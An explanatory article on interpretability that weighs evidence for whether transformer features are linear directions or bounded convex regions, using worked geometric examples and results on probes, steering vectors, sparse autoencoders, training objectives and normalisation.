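# Evidence that transformer features are directions rather than convex regions

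## What do "direction" and "convex region" mean inside a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It turns each word or word fragment of a text into a long list of numbers, then reworks those numbers layer by layer until they yield a prediction of what comes next. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the intermediate numbers represent. Most of them assume that each property of the text, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and that the property is stronger the further a point lies along that direction. In a rival account, which goes back to the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors and his theory of human concepts, a property corresponds to a bounded, convex region of the space. Convex means roughly that the region has no dents, holes or gaps.

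### The path of one token

Suppose a model receives the fragment "le chat dort sur le" ("the cat is sleeping on the") and must predict the next word. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we assume each of the five words here is one token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to one vector per token. We can use the final "le" as an example.

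The model looks the token up in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. The row for "le" is the same whatever text surrounds the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of a row at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The row is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token.

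Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only part that passes information from one token to another. It contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the activation of "le" by one matrix to get a query vector, and the activations of all five tokens by a second matrix to get their keys. The dot product of the query with a key (multiply the matching entries and add up) gives that token a score. The head scales the scores down and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A third matrix gives each token a value vector, often with only 64 or 128 entries. The head averages the value vectors using the weights, which might be 0.6 for "sur", 0.3 for "chat" and 0.1 for the other three together. An output matrix maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to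 the stream.

The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It first compares the activation with many learned patterns, again by dot products with the rows of a matrix. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output is the value of one neuron, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a fixed output vector. The MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's value and adds the results to the residual stream.

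Modern transformers normalise the activation before each part. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The first two steps place every vector on a sphere, so doubling an activation doesn't change what the next part receives. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and "tapis" (carpet) might have the highest one.

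Nothing in this machinery assigns "French" to a particular coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that, normalisation aside, you could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, and some do track a recognisable property. But many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a single neuron that might fire for city names, date formats and programming tokens. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the model's activations carry, must therefore usually be represented by something other than a single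 coordinate.

### Points, directions and regions on a sheet of paper

We can draw directions and convex regions if each activation has only two numbers. An activation such as (3, 1) is then a point on a sheet of paper, or equally the arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is a line through the origin, pointing along an arrow of length one such as (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is the dot product of the activation with this arrow, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is also how far along the line we land if we drop a perpendicular from the point. Adding twice the arrow moves the point to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength by 2, to 4.6.

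A direction gives each point a score on a continuous scale, so a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the points that pass are all the points on one side of a straight line perpendicular to the arrow. This region is called a half-space (on paper, a half-plane). That line is its only boundary, so a point still belongs however far it lies along the arrow.

A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Discs and triangles are convex, but crescents, rings and pairs of separate islands are not, because some of those segments pass outside the shape. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) define a set S as convex if, for all x and y in S and every t between 0 and 1, the point tx + (1 − t)y is also in S. They add that the overlap of two convex regions is always convex,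 while their union need not be. If the regions for "red" and "square" are convex, the region for "red and square" is too, but the region for "red or square" may not be. A convex region is also an overlap of half-spaces, possibly infinitely many; a triangle takes three. A single half-space is therefore an unbounded convex region, so the direction and convex-region accounts are not cleanly exclusive.

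The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) uses convex hulls to build concepts from examples. The hull of the examples, a triangle in the paper's drawing, is the core of the concept, and membership decreases with distance from it.

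### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Researchers were looking for directions before transformers existed. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of earlier networks, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if a single direction led from male words to female ones. Such analogies are less reliable than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

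Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea the form in which most of the field now uses it, the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). It joins two claims: that activations break down into features which one can understand independently, and that each feature has its own direction. In symbols,

activation = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

where each s is the strength of a feature and each d its direction. For the final "le" a model might hold "French" at 2, "a noun comes next" at 3, and thousands of other features at zero.

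The strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text, and Elhage and colleagues expect them to be complicated. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear. The claim is also only as definite as the word "feature", for which they consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They have the last in mind, though they concede that it is slightly circular. Lee and colleagues found five papers that used the claim's name up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and the name now covers versions of differing strength.

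A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, which seems far too few for everything a language model has to represent. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with m. The drawback is interference, meaning that a feature that is present also produces a faint reading on features that are absent.

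Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such an arrangement by training very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, the solution depended on sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

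In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows of length one stand 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two arrows. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset before it can remove the faint positive ones. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the false readings add up to 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from a real reading. Sparsity matters because rare features seldom occur together. A purely linear network, without the ReLU, kept only as many features as it had dimensions. These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, rare features are the natural candidates for superposition by the reasoning in *From Approximation to Emergence*, while frequent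 or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

### Gärdenfors' convex regions

The rival account began as a theory of human thought. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, starts from similarity. People can order and compare things by qualities such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness, which he calls "quality dimensions". These dimensions form a conceptual space. Each object is a point in that space, and objects are more similar when their points are closer together. Orange, for example, is closer to yellow than to blue. The dimensions can have different shapes. Weight is a line that starts at zero, and hue is a circle.

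Most sets of points in such a space make useless concepts. Gärdenfors' proposal, as worded in *Concept Formation*, is that "a natural category is a convex region of a conceptual space". Natural categories are the kind that languages have words for and people learn without much instruction. If two shades both count as red, every shade between them should count as red too. A convex region can be unbounded, so "hot" qualifies even though it extends up the temperature scale without limit.

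The best evidence for convexity comes from colour, because the colour words of human languages appear to divide colour space into convex regions. Strößner, in *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, credits Gerhard Jäger with an evolutionary argument that establishes convexity for simple concepts like these. She adds that the argument does not extend easily to most nouns, such as "apple", which combine colour, shape, taste and other properties.

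Another reason comes from prototypes. Psychologists have found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. An orange, for instance, is seen as a more typical fruit than a kumquat. Suppose each concept has a prototype, its most typical point, and every object belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. The space then splits into Voronoi cells, one around each prototype, and these cells must be convex. The points closer to prototype p than to prototype q form a half-space, on one side of the flat boundary midway between them. The cell of p is the overlap of these half-spaces for every rival q, and overlaps of half-spaces are convex. The proof relies on straight-line distance. Under some other distance measures, the boundary bends and a cell can be non-convex. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, rejects the convexity criterion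 altogether.

Convex concepts should also be easy to learn. A learner who uses prototypes has to remember only one point per concept, rather than how every object is classified, and can estimate that point by averaging a few examples. Tětková and colleagues note that convexity also allows interpolation, because anything between two known examples of a concept belongs to that concept too.

None of this is guaranteed to hold in a transformer, whose activation space comes from training on text prediction rather than from human judgements of similarity. Tětková and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet examined whether the regions in learned representations are convex. Proposals specific to such networks have followed, including the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which is that an activation is a sum of points from a few convex regions.

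### The tools, and what they assume

Much of the evidence comes from a few tools. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read a feature from activations. To probe for "French", a researcher collects activations from French and non-French text and fits the direction and threshold that best separate them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a flat boundary can pick out.

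Steering changes an activation while the model is running, to see whether the model's behaviour also changes. Contrastive activation addition, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines, adds a steering vector to the residual stream. This vector is the average difference between activations for examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not. Other methods move the activation towards a chosen point.

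A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use as few directions as possible. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction to guess what it stands for.

All of these methods assume that features are directions. The probe fits a direction, the usual steering vector pushes activations along one, and the SAE's output has the same form as the LRH formula. Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that assume the hypothesis to justify such methods, eleven that offer supporting examples and six that offer counterexamples. If some features are bounded regions instead, the methods may work only partly, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to monitor or control a model. Steering towards a region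 can push the activation out the far side, and an SAE may split one concept across several dictionary entries. Braun gives some reason to take this worry seriously. He tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, and found that it worked reliably for some behaviours and poorly for others. It did worse where the individual activation differences pointed in different directions and where examples with and without the behaviour overlapped along the steering vector. He concludes that a single direction is often too crude an approximation of the behaviour, though his measurements don't show what shape would fit better.

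## Where do the two accounts predict different things?

An accurate linear probe fits both accounts, because the half-space it picks out is a convex region. If a probe separates French activations from non-French ones with 99% accuracy, the French ones might extend without limit along a direction, or they might fill a small patch on one side of the boundary. The last step of a classifier is even less informative. Tětková and colleagues prove that a linear classifier, with or without a softmax, always divides its input space into convex regions. The two accounts disagree only when the region is bounded, so "region" means a bounded region from here on.

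A failed linear probe also doesn't settle whether features are directions or convex regions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish linear superposition, where a linear readout recovers a feature, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear readout does. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions is an example of non-linear superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but if the five vary independently and by equal amounts, the best linear readout explains only two fifths of the variance of each.

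### A triangle that looks like a direction

Suppose a feature's region is the triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), and that activations without the feature lie at (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). A probe along (1, 0) scores each point by its first coordinate. Points in the triangle score between 1 and 3, and the two activations without the feature score −1, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

Now we steer along the probe's direction. Adding (3, 0) to (−1, 0) gives (2, 0), which is inside the triangle. Adding (6, 0) instead gives (5, 0), which is two units beyond the far corner. The probe's score rises from −1 to 2 to 5. At (5, 0), the feature is stronger than anywhere in the triangle if it is a direction, but absent if it is the triangle.

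Whether adding (3, 0) puts a point inside the triangle also depends on where the point starts. The other non-member moves to (2, 1), which is outside because the triangle's upper edge is only 0.5 high there. A member at (1.5, 0) moves out of the triangle to (4.5, 0). The probe's output rises by 3 in every case.

We could instead move each activation towards a point. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use the formula

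new activation = (1 − α)x + αμ

where x is the old activation, μ is the centre of a region, and α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way to the centre). The triangle's centre is (5/3, 0). At α = 0.75 our two non-members reach (1, 0) and (1, 0.25), both on the triangle's left edge. They stay inside from there on, because a convex region contains the whole segment from its edge to its centre.

Ordinary data could also reveal the triangle if they included a non-member on its far side. With one at (5, 0), no straight line separates members from non-members, because the segment from (−1, 0) to (5, 0) runs through the triangle. But text may never produce an activation there. Steering can, although the model then has to process an activation unlike any produced in training.

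### Tests that separate the accounts

The triangle gives us three tests: increasing the steering strength, changing the starting point, and comparing a vector with a target point. Two more tests concern how features combine.

In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes two properties that features should have if they are directions. The first, "composition as addition", means that several features together give the sum of their separate contributions. The second, "intensity as scaling", means that a stronger feature gives a longer vector pointing the same way. The scale need not start at the origin, because a fixed offset can shift the zero point of every feature. Olah considers these two properties more important than the idea that each feature occupies a single dimension. He writes that if they fail, much of the field's reasoning about model weights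 has to start again.

The average of two points in a convex region is always in the region, but their sum may not be. The average of (1, 1) and (3, 0) is (2, 0.5), on the triangle's edge, while their sum is (4, 1), outside it. The weights in an average must also sum to one, so raising one means lowering at least one other. For example, the point (2, 0) is a quarter of each left-hand corner plus half of (3, 0), and moving it closer to (3, 0) requires less weight on at least one of the left-hand corners. In the LRH formula, each strength can rise without affecting the others.

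The Minkowski representation hypothesis (MRH) complicates this test, because it treats each activation as a sum of points from several regions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for DINOv2, an image transformer. In the paper's example, the activation for part of a picture of a rabbit combines one point each from an animal region, a position region and a depth region. "Rabbit" and "on the left" would then add freely, as the LRH requires. The trade-off should appear between features that share a region, such as "rabbit" and "dog".

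The last test compares how accurately dictionaries of the same size rebuild activations. An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions, each scaled by any positive amount. A region-based method rebuilds it from weighted averages of landmark points, or from a region's centre plus a small local offset. The method whose form matches the model should be more accurate.

| Test | If the feature is a direction | If the feature is a bounded convex region |
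|---|---|---|
| Increase the steering strength | The feature keeps getting stronger | The effect peaks, then levels off or reverses as the activation leaves the region |
| Combine the feature with others | Strengths add freely | Features that share a region trade off against each other |
| Add one vector to many different activations | The gain is the same everywhere | The gain depends on where the activation starts |
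| Steer to a point, or along a vector | A vector of the right length works as well as a point | The point works better, especially from scattered starting points |
| Rebuild activations from a dictionary | Sums of a few directions do better | Weighted averages of landmark points do as well or better |

All of these tests are harder to interpret in a real transformer than in theory. Fel and colleagues derive the first prediction from the MRH. Steering has its maximum effect when the activation reaches the landmark, and further movement takes it away from valid activations. They suggest that this could explain why steering with SAE features stops helping or backfires at high strengths. But normalisation can also make the effect of a direction level off. Suppose the activation is (0, 1), we add c times (1, 0), and the next layer rescales the result to length one. The first coordinate becomes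 0.71 at c = 1, 0.95 at c = 3 and 0.995 at c = 10, so it can hardly grow further. The second coordinate falls from 0.71 to 0.32 to 0.10, so the rest of the activation's content shrinks, which may be enough to ruin the text. A plateau is therefore weak evidence for regions. A reversal is better evidence if researchers measure the feature itself rather than the general quality of the output, because the rescaling in this example never makes the first coordinate fall as c increases.

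Steering to a point also has an unfair advantage over adding a fixed vector, because it adjusts the change to each activation and stops at the target. A fairer comparison would be to set every activation's score along the direction to the target's score. In our example, that means setting the first coordinate to 5/3. This moves (−1, 0) into the triangle but moves (−1, 1) to (5/3, 1), which is still too high. On the direction account, both should have worked. Steering to a point also has a drawback, since at α = 1 it erases everything else in the activation. If it works better, that shows that location matters, but not that the region is convex. Shafran and colleagues found that complex concepts typically spread over several neighbouring regions, and a union of convex regions may not be convex.

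The dictionary test favours directions. Every weighted average of landmark points is also a sum of vectors with positive strengths, so a dictionary of directions could in principle copy a region-based one by storing the landmarks as vectors. An SAE might therefore fit better merely because it has fewer constraints, and a region-based method that matched it despite having more would be more informative. Even a match would not identify the model's regions. Fel and colleagues point out that different sets of regions can generally have the same Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each region. For instance, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. They suggest that attention weights and activations from earlier layers could help narrow down the choice.

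### How much does the LRH claim?

Only the strong form of the LRH makes these predictions about every feature. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two versions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak LRH says that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong LRH says that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak version but that the strong one was much more speculative, because successful examples don't show that the remaining features are like them. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. That hypothesis also assumes that each direction has a meaning people can understand. Smith criticised this assumption most firmly,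 but he remained sceptical of the hypothesis even without it.

Lee and colleagues have a different objection to the weak version, which is that hardly anything could refute it. Its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the claim covers only some features, and not that one. Successful examples don't establish a general case either. Studies of gender include turning "king" into "queen" and examining gender bias in sentences about a nurse, but a result for one need not hold for the other. Old results also may not apply to new models, which have new activation spaces.

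Their remedy is to make the claim about one case at a time. A researcher must fix the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average over the dataset of loss(W·h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation for input x at that layer, f(x) is the feature's true value, the loss measures the error, and ε is the error we are willing to tolerate. If the loss counts misclassifications and ε is 0.05, a probe with 95% accuracy is good enough. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, because a probe can find information that later layers ignore. To support it, a researcher has to specify an intervention on the activation and show that the output changes as it would if the feature had changed.

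This definition makes the LRH falsifiable, but it doesn't distinguish directions from regions. Our triangle meets the first condition with no errors if W = (1, 0) and b = 0. It can also meet the second if the model's output depends on whether the activation lies in the triangle. The difference between the triangle's centre and the average non-member is (8/3, −1/2), and adding this vector takes both non-members inside. To rule out the triangle, a researcher would have to specify a range of intervention strengths and starting points rather than rely on one successful intervention.

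Other authors divide the hypothesis by the kind of evidence it needs. Victor Veitch, a statistician, said in a 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that people were using the term for at least three distinct things. Lee and colleagues give the versions from his paper with Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe. In the subspace version, the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" share a common subspace, which for a single direction is a line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a steering vector changes the concept. Veitch's paper unites the three using a "causal inner product", a specially chosen way of measuring angles between vectors.

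In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where the model writes features into its activations as a linear sum, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. They show that accessibility is a meaningfully stronger requirement. The pentagon's features are represented linearly, but a linear readout can't recover them accurately. For the triangle, a linear readout can accurately recover membership, although membership isn't a quantity that grows along a line.

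### Why probes and steering vectors are different objects

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that researchers need to justify treating a successful probe and a successful steering vector as evidence for the same direction, as they often do. A steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a score. A computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but the numbers change differently when we describe the activations in new coordinates.

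Suppose we relabel every point (x, y) as (x, x + y). The displacement (3, 0) becomes (3, 3), because moving three units in x now also raises the second coordinate by three. The probe (1, 0) stays the same, since the first coordinate hasn't changed. The two vectors used to point the same way and are now 45 degrees apart, although every score and movement is unchanged. In general, if a matrix A gives the new coordinates, a displacement v becomes Av, while a probe w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to keep its scores unchanged. A subspace becomes another subspace of the same dimension and, unlike a displacement or a probe, has no strength or length.

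The "group" in the title is the set of coordinate changes that a researcher treats as mere redescription. Yao and colleagues prove that if this group contains every invertible linear change, the only consistent rule for turning probes into displacements turns every probe into zero. A useful conversion requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and a smaller group of changes that preserve it. They conclude that two claims bear directly on each other only if they concern the same kind of object and the same group. Otherwise, both claims may be true, but neither supports the other unless someone supplies a conversion.

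Yao and colleagues' main example is a study of refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who averaged the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues added this vector to activations at its full length, so its size mattered. They also scaled it to length one and removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on the line through the vector. Both interventions worked, and the study presents them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that this conclusion is stronger than either result supports. They note that an earlier steering method, from Kenneth Li and colleagues, partly dealt with the problem by scaling its vector to the spread of activations along the chosen direction.

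The argument is conceptual and doesn't show that any particular finding about directions is false. How much it matters also depends on where researchers measure. In a model with RMSNorm, we can rotate the residual stream or rescale it uniformly, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. A probe and a steering vector that were aligned before these changes remain aligned, so comparing their directions there is reasonable. The problem is more serious inside an attention head. We can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys, at least in ordinary dot-product attention, so what the model computes doesn't fix the angles between keys. Tětková and colleagues prove that convexity survives every such change of coordinates.

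### Which version the region account denies

The region account contradicts the strong LRH. It is compatible with the weak LRH, because some features could be directions while others are bounded regions, and with the measurement version whenever the non-members lie on one side of the region.

If a feature is a bounded region, intensity as scaling fails. The intervention version also fails if it is meant to hold at every strength and from every starting point, and the subspace version usually fails if it requires a single direction. For example, the movements from (−1, 0) to the corners (1, 1) and (3, 0) are (2, 1) and (4, 0), which point in different directions. Such movements are nearly parallel only if the region is small compared with its distance from the non-members. In that case, one steering vector of the right length will work from nearby starting points, and a researcher will discover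 that the feature is bounded only by trying a longer vector.

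## Why would the architecture produce directions?

Much of a transformer reads the residual stream through dot products with fixed vectors. A dot product keeps growing as an activation moves along the vector, so it can't show that the activation has left a bounded region. This is why the probe's score in the triangle example kept rising after the activation left the triangle. If the rest of the model uses such a score unchanged, the feature works as a direction, whatever shape its members fill. Whether this happens depends on which parts of the model read linearly, what training rewards, what normalisation preserves and how many features have to fit in the residual stream.

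### Linear readouts

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that directions follow from the architecture. They start from two linear interfaces, the unembedding matrix and the value and output matrices in each attention head. The value and output matrices act linearly on the activations once the head has computed its attention weights.

Their main result, the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, concerns "communicable" features. A feature here is any function f that assigns a value to each context, and a context is a sequence of tokens plus a position in it. To be communicable, the feature must take the same value in at least two different contexts, as it might for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". A linear interface must also be able to recover the value. For the unembedding matrix W, this means that some fixed list of weights φ, one per vocabulary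 entry, satisfies

φ · (W h(c)) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the activation and g turns the feature's value into a number. The theorem states that every communicable feature has an invariant subspace. Such a subspace contains all the information about the feature in every context, and it depends only on the feature and the model's parameters.

To prove this, we can merge φ and W into one vector w, so that the reading is w · h(c). If two contexts give the same reading, the difference between their activations is perpendicular to w. With w = (1, 0), for example, the activations (2, 3) and (2, −1) both give a reading of 2. Only the part of an activation along w affects the reading, and w is the same in every context, so in the simplest case the invariant subspace is the line through w.

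One objection is that the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. It covers only features that a fixed linear readout can recover, and it gives no reason to think that a particular feature, such as sarcasm, is one of them. The assumption is also stricter than requiring an accurate linear probe, because the readout must give exactly the same number for every context in which the feature has the same value.

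The theorem also does not rule out bounded regions. Suppose the activations with a feature fill the segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and those without it lie at (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). The reading along (1, 0) is 1 for every activation with the feature and −1 for every activation without it, so the feature is communicable. The activations with the feature still form a bounded convex region, and the theorem does not assign a meaning to a reading of 5.

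For a feature with K linearly separable values, Saurez and colleagues show that the subspace has at most K − 1 dimensions, which means one for a yes-or-no feature and up to six for the days of the week. They acknowledge that they don't establish when a larger subspace shrinks to a single direction, and that the theorem may not extend to the queries and keys that decide where a head attends. The theorem also doesn't cover MLPs, since they apply a nonlinear function to their dot products, and several neurons together can detect a bounded region.

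The vector w is also only the direction along which the model reads the feature. Garg and colleagues show that the model could write the same feature along a very different direction. One version of their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, with a vector c for each feature and two extra vectors, a and b, that all features share. The model writes each feature along c + 3a and reads it along c + 3b. The extra vectors barely affect the readings, because they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every c. But the writing and reading vectors for one feature have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, while the writing vectors for any two features have one of about 0.9. This requires long vectors. If every writing and reading vector must have a length close to one, the two vectors for each feature have to point in nearly the same direction, and the vectors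 for different features have to be nearly perpendicular.

### What happens without a linear readout

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing the unembedding with an MLP so that the final readout was not linear. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting it influence the transformer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy and the probe about 20%, where guessing would give about 1%. With some random seeds, the transformer instead arranged the numbers in a circle, which turns the arithmetic into rotation, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

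This result shows that training does not always make information linearly readable when the model does not need it to be. It is weaker evidence that linear readouts create directions, because an ordinary unembedding with 95% accuracy would itself have been an equally accurate linear probe. The experiment may even count against directions in the middle of a model, because the later attention heads and MLPs that read a middle layer together form a nonlinear readout, much like the MLP in the experiment.

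Saurez and colleagues also tested what they call the Self-Reference Property, the prediction that a word naming a feature also supplies its direction. For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, they compared the output for a class name, such as "France", with the average output for prompts that imply the class without naming it. They report in the text that the output for the name had a higher cosine similarity with the average for its own class than with those for other classes in 89.6 to 98.6% of heads. The percentages printed with their plot differ slightly, ranging from 86.0% for cartoon characters to 97.6% for animals.

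A compact region could pass this test as easily as a direction, as long as the class name lies near the middle of its class. The property also doesn't appear in every transformer. With the class names used as a classifier, the best head in LLaMA3-8B sorted six classes of animal with 84.22% accuracy. In GPT-2 Small, the best head scored 17.37% on six emotions, which is about chance, although the model's text output scored 49.80%. GPT-2 has the same linear interfaces, so those interfaces alone can't be enough to produce the property.

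### What training rewards

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes directions to the training objective rather than to a particular architecture. The paper uses a simplified model of language with a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each complete combination of answers corresponds to one next token, and a context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so the word could be "king" or "queen".

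The language model assigns a vector e to each context and a vector u to each token, and applies a softmax to their dot products. When we divide one token's probability by another's, the softmax's denominator cancels, which leaves

ln [P(king | context) / P(queen | context)] = e(context) · (u(king) − u(queen))

Suppose the odds of the male word against the female word are the same for every male-female pair, such as king/queen and man/woman, and in every context that leaves gender open. Then each of these contexts' vectors has the same dot product with u(king) − u(queen) as with u(man) − u(woman). The two differences must be identical, apart from any component orthogonal to all of these context vectors, so gender has a single direction, as in the old word analogies.

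The equal-odds condition holds if all the concepts are statistically independent, which is unrealistic for pairs such as gender and occupation. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In the degenerate case where male and female are equally likely, all of the dot products are zero, so the difference has no component along any of these context vectors.

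Contexts that do settle the concept supply a second argument. A context that settles the gender as female should give "king" a probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little by pushing the vectors for "queen" and "king" further apart. Jiang and colleagues analyse a case with only two contexts, one that settles the concept as "yes" (with vector e₁) and one that settles it as "no" (with vector e₀). For a word pair whose vectors differ by Δ, the loss is

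exp(−Δ · e₁) + exp(Δ · e₀)

Each step of gradient descent adds some of e₁ to Δ and subtracts some of e₀. Every word pair has the same loss, so all the differences grow without limit in the same direction, and their random starting values matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between any two differences approaches 1. If training adjusts the context vectors too, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, then e₁ − e₀ ends up pointing the same way as the word differences, so the same direction can be used to change the concept and to measure it.

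This second argument concerns whether features are bounded, which the theorem on invariant subspaces does not settle. The loss keeps falling as the vectors grow, so it does not favour keeping a feature within a fixed range. In a real transformer, however, normalisation limits the length of the final activation, so the growth has to come from the unembedding vectors.

Jiang and colleagues checked the theory by training small models on simulated data with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them. Vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities between 0.971 and 0.997, so in practice the directions appeared without the independence condition. In LLaMA-2-7B, they took the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences and compared it with word-pair differences for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference aligned better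 with the matching concepts than with the others, but less closely than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may not fit into one dimension.

They also found that the vectors for different concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular, as their theory predicts. This is weaker support than it seems because, as Lee and colleagues note, even the vectors for random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

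Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs apply only to the last layer. The formula multiplies a context vector directly by the unembedding vectors, which happens only to the final activation. An activation from a middle layer first passes through more attention heads and MLPs, so nothing about its shape follows from the cancellation in the softmax. The proofs don't model the layers, since they treat e and u as lookup tables with a freely adjustable vector for each entry. Yet experiments generally find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

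### What normalisation preserves

Normalisation applies at every layer, so each attention or MLP sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the activation. This makes distance from the origin an unreliable way to store information. Suppose the first coordinate carries "French", the second carries everything else, and normalisation rescales each activation to length one. Then (2, 1.5) becomes (0.8, 0.6), while (2, 4.8) becomes about (0.38, 0.92). Both activations started with the same amount of "French", but the sublayer receives less than half as much of it in the second case. If "French" is a direction, it is still present there, only weaker, but if it is the region where the first coordinate lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the unrelated content has pushed the activation outside it.

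Saurez and colleagues prove the corresponding result for layer normalisation. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scales maps a feature's direction to a new direction that is the same in every context. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the feature's strength. The exception is a direction with the same value in every coordinate, which subtracting the mean removes.

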